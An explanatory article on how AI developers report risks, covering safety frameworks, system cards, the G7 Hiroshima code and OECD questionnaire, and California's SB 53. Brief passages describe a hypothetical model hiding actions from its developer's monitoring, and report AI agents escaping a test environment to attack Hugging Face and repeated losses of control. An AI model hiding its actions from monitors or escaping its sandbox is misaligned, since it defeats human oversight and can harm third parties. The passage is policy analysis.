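# Transparency reporting by developers on the risks of generative AI systems

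## What a risk report is and who asks for one

In transparency reporting on AI risk, companies that build generative AI systems write down what they know about the harm those systems could do, and either publish it or give it to a public authority. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video. They run on foundation models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications. The most capable foundation models at any given time are called frontier models, and most of the rules in this field concern them.

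The organisation that trains a model is its developer, or "provider" in European Union law. A deployer is an organisation that builds someone else's model into its own product or work, as a bank might for a customer-service assistant. Reporting duties fall mainly on developers because they have the information. They run the tests, see how the model behaves in training, and may use it internally for months before anyone else can. California's law on frontier models is based on this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies some power to check.

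In these reports, "risk" can mean anything from bias, unfair treatment and loss of privacy, which affect people using ordinary products today, to mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. A report can cover one end of this range thoroughly and leave out the other entirely.

### Five documents

People call several different documents "transparency reports", and some of the disagreement about whether developers are open enough comes from confusing them. To tell them apart, suppose that a developer called Marlow is about to train a frontier model called Osprey.

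Before Osprey exists, Marlow publishes a *safety framework*, a standing public document on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if a test comes out badly. Marlow might commit, for example, to holding back a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon until safeguards bring the risk down. The framework contains no test results, since there is nothing to test yet, and its readers are mostly regulators, researchers and other developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research organisation METR's comparison of three early frameworks, found that each included conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards fall short. Companies choose their own titles for these documents, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

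When Marlow releases Osprey in June, it publishes a *release report*, which developers usually call a model card or system card. The report describes what Osprey can do, where it fails, which tests Marlow ran and how they came out. Deployers read it to decide whether Osprey suits their purpose. Researchers and journalists read it together with Marlow's framework to check whether Marlow did what it promised there. If Osprey scored just under the danger line for biological weapons, for example, they would find the score in the release report but would need the framework to see where the line was.

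Osprey had been writing code inside Marlow since March, but no release report was due because outsiders could not use the model. A *regulatory filing*, a risk report sent to a public authority, can cover that period, though the public may never see it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The act, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts these summaries from the state's public records law. Like the release report, Marlow's filing describes a model, but only a few officials will read it.

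An *organisation-level report* describes a company. Marlow might answer a fixed set of questions about who signs off a release, how it handles security flaws that outsiders find, and what it does about personal data in its training material. The report could use Osprey as an example or not mention it at all. Submissions under the G7's Hiroshima code are the main example of this type of report, and the most likely readers are governments and business customers.

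In September, Marlow's engineers discover that Osprey has been concealing some of its actions from the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This calls for an *incident report*, a notice that a specific harmful or dangerous event has occurred, which goes first to an authority that may have to act on it. California allows 15 days from discovery to file the report, or 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file these reports.

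Marlow writes the other four itself. Whatever law applies, each is a company's account of its own conduct or product, and readers have to treat it as self-reported.

### Codes, commitments and laws

Three kinds of instrument ask developers for these documents. They differ in what happens to a company that does not deliver.

A voluntary code, such as the Hiroshima code, is a text that governments or an international body write and that companies may choose to follow. Marlow never promised to follow the Hiroshima code, so it would not break a promise by ignoring it.

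Once Marlow has signed a public commitment, anyone can compare its conduct with the text. If it falls short, it faces no fine, but it suffers embarrassment and perhaps a harder time with legislators, who can cite the lapse as a reason for legal requirements.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. The EU AI Act also allows fines for developers of general-purpose models that don't meet its requirements.

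A single document often meets a code, a signed commitment and a legal duty at the same time, as Osprey's release report can. SB 53 expressly accepts a model card or system card if it contains the required information. This overlap makes it hard to tell from a report alone how easily the developer could drop any part of it. Suppose Osprey's report has a chapter on bias and a chapter on catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, Marlow could drop the bias chapter from its next report but would still have to include a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

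### When a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can also become a legal duty without any change to its wording. SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework that addresses ten listed topics, but it leaves the substance to them. For instance, Marlow must describe how it uses outside assessors, though it does not have to use them for every model. If Marlow nevertheless writes that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, that commitment becomes legally binding.

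First, the act bars a large developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about its implementation of, or compliance with," its framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If Marlow skips the outside test but states in Osprey's release report that it followed its framework, it violates the act, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Second, the act penalises a developer for failing to comply with its framework, so skipping the test is a violation even if Marlow says nothing about it.

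The weakness is that a cautious company can protect itself by promising less, because a framework full of "may" and "where appropriate" is hard to breach. Marlow can also amend a promise it regrets, though it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with the state's new law, SB 53. In it, the company committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no tiers in the release reports for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and alleged at least three breaches of the law. "It's totally up to them to choose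 what the rules are," its founder, Tyler Johnston, told the reporters. The law requires a company to follow the rules it chooses.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices line up with regulation. This is a fair answer for cyber offence, because the older framework produced a published rating for Astra, but a weaker one for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. The disagreement is about what OpenAI committed to do, and before 2026 it would have had no legal significance.

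Older laws can have a similar effect. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on public-nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute forbidding unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in a secure environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that "these statements were misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking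 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, and said that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

These are allegations, and the penalty sought under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total would depend largely on how many violations a court counted. But the argument doesn't depend on an AI statute, because it treats an assurance about safety like any other claim a business makes. The complaint is also relevant to the difference between publishing and filing. According to Xinhua, it alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators and had disclosed 27 to the public.

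### From model cards to the Seoul commitments

The release report developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 and published in final form in 2019. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as short, readable documents that accompany a machine-learning model and explain what it is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises more from the whole product, including its data, filters and interface, than from the model alone.

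Both forms became common, but developers now use different names for them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with long sections on safety tests, Google favours model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect the lack of a standard format to confuse anyone comparing products.

Model cards were a professional custom for five years before reporting became a promise to a government. In July 2023, several companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the Biden administration. In the sixth, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, serious limits on performance, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately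 try to make the model misbehave. They should also discuss the harm a model might do to society, such as its effects on fairness and bias. Companies need to report evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

The words "within scope" narrow the commitment considerably. It covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 among the models a new one must surpass. The text does not specify whether the frontier is that of July 2023 or moves as the field advances. If it is fixed at July 2023, almost any major model released now is covered. If it moves, the commitment covers only a model that is the most powerful in the world when it is released.

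It is also not very clear when the promise ends. The companies intended it to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, but the same administration's executive order addressing foundation models was later rescinded, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025. Binding rules came from the states instead. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, not with fairness or bias, so by the 2023 promise's own terms, the law has not replaced that part of it. Companies have kept the commitments unevenly.

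The next commitments were narrower in subject and more exact. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

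The seventh paragraph of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, commits signatories to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself what counts as disproportionate. It should still share what it cannot publish with trusted parties, including its home government, which is the idea behind a regulatory filing. Under the eighth paragraph, it should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of its AI systems.

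Signatories also reaffirmed, in almost the same words, the White House promise to publicly report capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. But the Seoul text omits the phrase about discussing fairness and bias, and it mentions societal risks only as a subject for research. It thus shifted the focus from a model's effects on ordinary users towards its possible role in a catastrophe, and much of the later American legislation has the same emphasis.

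The Seoul promise fared better than its predecessor. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments (2024). Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, though most risk-management initiatives remained voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). California's legislature built on these frameworks in SB 53. It found that the major developers had made them an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law has required large developers to publish a framework since the start of 2026.

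### Instruments in force in December 2026

New York and Illinois have followed California, which brings to three the number of states with transparency laws for frontier models in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Neither newer law is in operation yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives 2027 as the start for Illinois's SB 315. The instruments that already apply, in order of date, are these:

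- July 2023: the White House voluntary commitments, signed by companies and open-ended until regulation covers the same issues.
- 15 August 2023: China's interim measures on generative AI services, a binding regulation.
- 30 October 2023: the G7 Hiroshima code, voluntary.
- 21 May 2024: the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by companies.
- 2 August 2025: the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, a law with penalties.
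- 1 January 2026: California's SB 53, a law with penalties.
- 22 January 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act, a law with penalties.

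## The G7 Hiroshima code and its public reports

The Hiroshima code has no legal force, but it asks developers to report on bias, discrimination and privacy as well as the catastrophic risks that California's SB 53 covers. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued the code in October 2023. They had begun the Hiroshima AI Process at a summit in Japan that May, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", from testing for dangerous capabilities to labelling AI-generated content. Action 3 deals with public reporting.

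### What Action 3 asks for

Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a developer should publicly report what its advanced systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate. This should include transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The reports should include, "for example":

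- details of the evaluations the developer has carried out for safety, security and societal risks, and for risks to human rights;
- what the model or system can do, and any significant limits on its performance that affect where people should use it;
- a discussion and assessment of its effects and risks for safety and society, among which the code names harmful bias, discrimination, threats to privacy or personal data, and effects on fairness;
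- the results of red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing, where the developer used it to judge whether the model was ready to leave development.

Developers should keep these reports up to date and write them clearly enough for deployers and users to interpret what the system produces.

The list closely follows the White House commitments of three months earlier but is broader. The G7 added human rights, discrimination and privacy. It also dropped two limits on the American commitment, which applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier and exempted dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

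### How much the wording leaves to the developer

The G7 did not define "significant". Suppose Marlow retrains Osprey in August so that it refuses fewer requests, and sells the result under the same name. In October it releases Osprey Mini, a cheaper and weaker version that soon has more users than the original. In November it builds the original Osprey into a product that sorts job applications.

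Perhaps none of these needs a report if "significant" means more capable than anything Marlow has released before, but all three probably do if it means a change in the risks people face. The August version may help with requests the June version refused, Mini may make more mistakes about some groups of people than the larger model does, and a hiring tool can discriminate in ways that a general chatbot can't. The risk-based reading fits the text better, since the code refers to systems as well as models and includes an instruction to act in a way "commensurate to the risks". But Marlow makes the decision, and nobody has the authority to overrule it.

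The word "release" also matters, since it leaves out Osprey's months of internal use before June.

The word "should" has less force in this code than in some others, because the G7 describes the whole document as "voluntary guidance". Even a developer that has endorsed the code faces no penalty for publishing nothing.

The phrase "for example" probably gives developers the most leeway, because it makes all four items in the list of contents illustrations. Marlow could publish a long report on Osprey's capabilities and red-teaming, leave out bias, and argue that the report still contained "meaningful information". Only the heading of Action 3, which covers capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, specifies content without that qualifier. The code therefore leaves developers more freedom over the evidence about risk than over content that is close to a product description.

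A developer also only has to give details of evaluations it has "conducted". If Marlow never tested Osprey for discrimination, it has no details to give. The item on discussing bias would still apply, but a paragraph expressing general concern might satisfy it.

### A questionnaire about the company

The code did not say how to check whether developers were following it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 committed to working with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, to develop a way to monitor it. The OECD piloted the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework that summer and launched it at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.

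The framework is a questionnaire. In its first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, an organisation answered 39 questions about itself in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks (eight questions);
2. managing risks and information security (eight);
3. transparency reporting on advanced AI systems (five);
4. governance and incidents (eight);
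5. marking AI-generated content (two);
6. research on safety and societal risks (four);
7. wider human and global interests (four).

The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that filling in the framework takes three to four hours, depending on how easily the organisation can gather the information. It also tells organisations to leave out anything confidential.

Only one of the 39 questions deals directly with the reports described in Action 3. It covers whether the organisation publishes clear documents on its systems' capabilities and limits, how often it updates them, how they reflect "new significant releases", and which of the contents listed in Action 3 they include. The answer can confirm that release reports exist, but it does not replace them.

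Suppose Marlow completes the questionnaire in April, writing that it publishes a system card with every release, and then releases Osprey in June and Osprey Mini in October. If both releases are significant, Marlow should publish a separate report on each under Action 3, including findings on bias and red-teaming. If Mini comes out without a card, Marlow's April statement was still accurate when made, and the OECD expects nothing further until the following April. Marlow would still appear to be in good standing to a reader who looked only at the OECD's website.

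In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic says it publishes model or system cards, or addendums to them, with each model release. On the contents listed in Action 3 of the code, the company wrote: "All of the information listed is included in publicly available documentation." To check that claim, a reader has to find the cards and go through them one at a time.

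The OECD questionnaire collects some information that release reports often omit. A system card might give a model's score on a biological-weapons test without saying who at the company could have stopped the release, or whether that person also runs the sales team. Bogen and colleagues argue that organisation-level reports connect individual models to the decisions behind them and make patterns across the industry easier to see. But the G7 code calls for disclosure about both models and organisations, since its Action 5 separately asks organisations to disclose their governance and risk-management policies. The questionnaire fits Action 5 much better than Action 3.

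### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) says it tested the new version with organisations from seven countries and aimed to make reporting simpler, especially for small and medium-sized companies. Microsoft, one of the companies that report, contributed to the informal task force behind the new version, according to IT Brief Australia.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions in seven sections, many of them with follow-ups. Respondents first state whether they are model developers, application developers (which build products on a model) or deployers (which put those products to use), and they can choose more than one role. They all fill in the same form, and symbols beside each question show which roles it applies to. Most questions apply to all three, but only model developers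 need to explain where their training data came from.

Some of the new questions are more specific than the old ones. Organisations now have to describe who has the authority to deploy a model and what evidence that person needs. They can also say whether a government AI safety institute took part in their red-teaming. If they build or use AI agents (systems that plan and act with some independence), they must say which controls they apply, such as limits on the agent's permissions or a way to interrupt it.

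The larger change is from open questions to tick boxes, usually with space for an explanation. This should make it much easier to count how many companies report a given practice. But a tick is often weak evidence, because several questions cover "any" of an organisation's products. For example, if Marlow has published red-teaming results for Osprey and nothing for Mini, it can truthfully tick the box for red-teaming results in the question about public documentation. A box for companies that update their documents "at or before major product releases" replaces the old question about how documents reflect "new significant releases".

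A ticked box also doesn't show how well a developer carries out a practice. Under version 2.0, a developer can tick boxes stating that it uses "isolated and secure test environments" and that it restricts outbound internet access during tests. It could tick both in good faith and still have an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Version 2.0 also drops the words "bias" and "discrimination". In the first version, the OECD asked how an organisation reduces "risks of harmful bias", and listed bias and discrimination among the subjects that public reports might cover. Organisations now describe their measures for "data quality and fairness", and can tick a box for publishing evaluations that include "differential outcomes across user groups". In the question on research, "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity" roughly replace "bias and disinformation".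 The OECD's announcement does not list these changes among its key updates.

A company can still write about discrimination under these headings, and "differential outcomes" is arguably a more exact term for what a test measures. But a company can now more easily answer a question about data quality without mentioning that a model treats some people unfairly. The G7 code names both bias and discrimination, so the questionnaire now follows the code less closely than before.

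Privacy still has its own question, where organisations tick the measures they use, such as encryption, customer controls over data retention, or techniques that let a model learn from data without exposing individuals. They must then describe the main measures. A separate question covers their published privacy policies.

### Who has filed

The OECD publishes every submission, and its list held 60 reports on 30 November 2026. Of these, 25 date from 2025 and make up the first round. The other 35 date from October and November 2026, after the launch of version 2.0, and 31 of them appeared on 2 October.

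Of the 25 organisations that filed in the first round, 16 filed again and nine had not returned. Another 19 were new, bringing the total to 35. Ten of the 35 are French, up from none in 2025, probably largely because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Many of the newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the advertising company Criteo, are not known for training frontier models. The OECD has got the broader range of participants it wanted, but this adds little to what the public knows about the most capable systems.

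At the launch in May, the OECD named 56 organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. By 30 November, 21 of them had done so. Another 14 organisations that were not on that list also filed, including Anthropic, Hitachi and the Japanese telecoms company NTT. The OECD encouraged organisations to file by 1 September so that their reports could be included in its next review, but the published pledge had no deadline, so the other 35 may still file.

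The table below shows where the best-known developers stood on 30 November. Google's entries in the last two columns are inferences, because the text of the OECD's lists does not name one American participant that is almost certainly Google.

| Developer | Filed in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Filed in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
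| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Amazon's only report is dated 31 October 2025. The OECD expects a new report at least every 12 months, so Amazon was about a month late. SoftBank, which also pledged, last filed in April 2025. The absence of Meta and xAI is more striking because both had already agreed to some public reporting when they signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

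To take part, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. These rules appear to exclude Zhipu.ai and the other Chinese developers, which are absent. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies could not file. One is the United Arab Emirates, where G42, another Seoul signatory, is based.

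### What the answers contain

In a table of submissions compiled by Bogen and colleagues, the first-round reports range from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's is the longest, while OpenAI's has 30 pages, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, filed 14 pages. Half of the 24 reports in the table have 17 pages or fewer.

A report's length is a poor guide to its substance, though. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable and still produced 43 pages. Anthropic's report is short because 36 of its 39 answers refer the reader elsewhere, usually to the company's online Transparency Hub.

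Anthropic's answer on bias is a single sentence that refers readers to a section of the hub "for the latest information about training data and bias evaluation results". On privacy, Anthropic points to another section of the hub and to its Privacy Center. The report itself does not describe any bias tests or results, or any method of keeping personal data out of a model's answers. Anthropic answered a question about staff training directly, saying that all employees receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after that.

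Answering with links lets a company that reports under several codes keep one page current instead of maintaining many copies, and the linked pages may hold more detail than the questionnaire would. But the company can rewrite those pages after it files. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page, part of the same hub, referred to the company's compliance with SB 53, a law that California passed five months after Anthropic filed its report. Someone who followed the links that summer would not have been reading what Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, and could not easily tell what had changed.

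OpenAI gave more of its answers in its own words. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first question, on how the company classifies risks, by describing several categories that it tracks and a scorecard that rates a model's capability and the risk left after mitigation. A model that scores "High" on capability needs additional safeguards. This is more informative than a link, but it summarizes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was already public.

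Bogen and colleagues found this pattern among developers of foundation models generally. Some wrote at length about their governance but relied on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links. The companies with the most staff available to answer and the most public attention sometimes gave less detail than small firms that had no existing documents to cite.

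### Comparing one report with another

One of the framework's stated purposes was to allow comparison, and the study by Bogen and colleagues is the most thorough test of whether it does. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published the study in January 2026 in partnership with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The researchers read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society groups, and major developers and deployers.

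Researchers were the largest group among the survey's 110 respondents. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. They were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so people who follow AI governance are probably overrepresented, and awareness elsewhere in the industry is likely to be lower. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. These problems affect the findings about the reports themselves less, since anyone can check those findings against the published submissions and they don't favor the large companies.

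The main finding is that the organisations described different things. Thirteen reported on company-wide practices, ten combined those with material on specific models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or other approach. About a third relied heavily on links. If one company describes its red-teaming policy and another describes the red-teaming of a single product, a customer has no good way to judge which tests more thoroughly.

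The looseness was partly deliberate, as the OECD set no page limit and left the questions open so that a telecoms company, a consultancy and a frontier developer could all take part. When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, several were unsure whether to write about models or the whole company, and from whose point of view. But *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, the researchers' account for the OECD's website, reports that participants also saw an advantage in this, because a broad definition of "advanced AI systems" let in companies that work with small or openly available models.

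The interviews also help explain why the reports differ so much in tone. Companies were writing for five audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and their own employees. Some wanted to show they were ready for future regulation, and others wanted to reassure clients. Preparing a report also had a benefit the public can't see, because it made different departments agree on terms and responsibilities. Many companies told the researchers that this preparation was worth as much to them as the publication.

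Version 2.0 deals with some of this. Respondents now declare their role at the start and tick the practices they follow on a standard list. Participants and researchers had requested both changes. But because many questions cover "any" product, readers still can't tell whether a practice applies to a company's most capable model or only to a minor one.

### The objection to ranking

In June 2025, the Tokyo researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports at a meeting of companies and other interested parties. Several participants strongly objected, fearing that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage organisations from taking part, and turn the reports into a way of showing off. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of its analysis, records the same objection and adds that a ranking "could penalise honesty".

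The companies have an interest in this question because their reports would be scored. Bogen and colleagues note that a company may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in its practices. But the concern about honesty is valid, because a score could penalize a company for admitting a gap. Suppose Marlow admits that it doesn't test for risks from several AI agents acting together, while a rival claims to do so after one afternoon's trial. A scorer would rank the rival higher because nobody has checked either report. Scores would also tend to reward long, fluent reports, which large companies can easily pay for.

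Without comparisons, developers get little credit for good practice. If customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, neither has much reason to spend more on the next report. The risk that ranking penalises honesty would shrink if someone verified the answers, so it is a stronger objection to ranking unverified claims than to ranking in general.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD confirms that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". According to the disclaimer above the list of reports, the OECD also "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before they go online. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

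Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire can appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public listing with their names and logos. The OECD states that the listing neither endorses them nor certifies that they comply with the code. It may remove an organisation that gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. But since the OECD doesn't examine the substance of the reports, it would probably need a journalist, a rival or an employee to point out the problem.

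Outside readers can't easily check the reports either. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked. On privacy, they tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining, for instance, how they obscure personal details in training data. These gaps were partly due to the wording of the questions, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?" and a company could just answer yes.

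Version 2.0 has more prompts for detail, and in a few places, such as the question on telling users that they are dealing with AI, respondents can note that a measure is only planned or in testing. The study had also recommended that organisations state whether anyone independent had audited parts of their submission, who did it and what they found, but the new form has no question about this.

All this affects how far readers can rely on the OECD's own analysis. In September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, summarised the 20 reports filed by then. (The OECD's website now says that the paper analysed 25, but five of those reports appeared after it did.) The paper found that larger technology firms focus more on risks to society as a whole and describe more advanced evaluation methods. Companies that sell to consumers publish model or system cards,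 whereas those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, which the public does not see. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few have adopted watermarks or similar technical markers. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reports varied widely and that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach.

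The reports are useful as a survey of what companies say they do. The OECD (2025) went further in its press release, announcing that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The reports can't establish that, because they are the developers' own accounts and the OECD had not checked them.

A second analysis should follow, drawing on reports that reached the OECD by 1 September 2026. On its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the OECD still calls it the "next analytical review". More standard answers should allow firmer counts of how many organisations claim each practice.

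Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* argues that, because nobody evaluates the answers, a company can complete the questionnaire in full and still get its facts wrong. The article proposes that G7 countries make reporting compulsory, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. Compulsory reporting could bring in Meta and xAI, which have not taken part so far, but someone would still have to check the answers.

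## United States state laws that require publication

California, New York and Illinois require some reporting from companies that train the most capable models. New York and Illinois copied much of the text of California's SB 53 almost word for word. All three laws deal with catastrophes, and none requires a developer to write about bias, fairness or everyday privacy. State lawmakers had earlier tried to hold developers accountable for bias, as Levy reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but governors vetoed or derailed those bills as too onerous for the industry.

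### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 has one threshold for computation and another for revenue. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations by a computer). The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other material changes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

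A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a start-up that belongs to a big technology group can count as large even if it has no revenue of its own. Most duties that concern risk apply only to large developers.

The act's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. A bank that trains another company's frontier model a little further on its own documents therefore appears to fall outside the act.

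Computation is a rough proxy for danger, since a smaller model could be good at designing pathogens. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The California Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and it invited public comments until June 2026 on its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. It can recommend a new threshold, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

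### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
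- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

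The words "single incident" exclude harms that are large only when added together. If Osprey helped thousands of fraudsters steal $2 billion in unconnected thefts, the total would exceed the financial threshold, but no single theft would. Marlow could leave that risk out of its SB 53 documents even if it understood the risk well. The same is true of the risk that a hiring tool treats a million applicants unfairly.

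### What large developers must put in a safety framework

A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. following national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
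5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new release report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model;
8. identifying and responding to serious incidents;
9. governing itself so that it actually carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

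The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish and justify the new version. The act does not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so a company could argue that each of several small edits is not material. It could also work under changed rules for up to a month before anyone outside the company knew about them.

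### What goes into a release report

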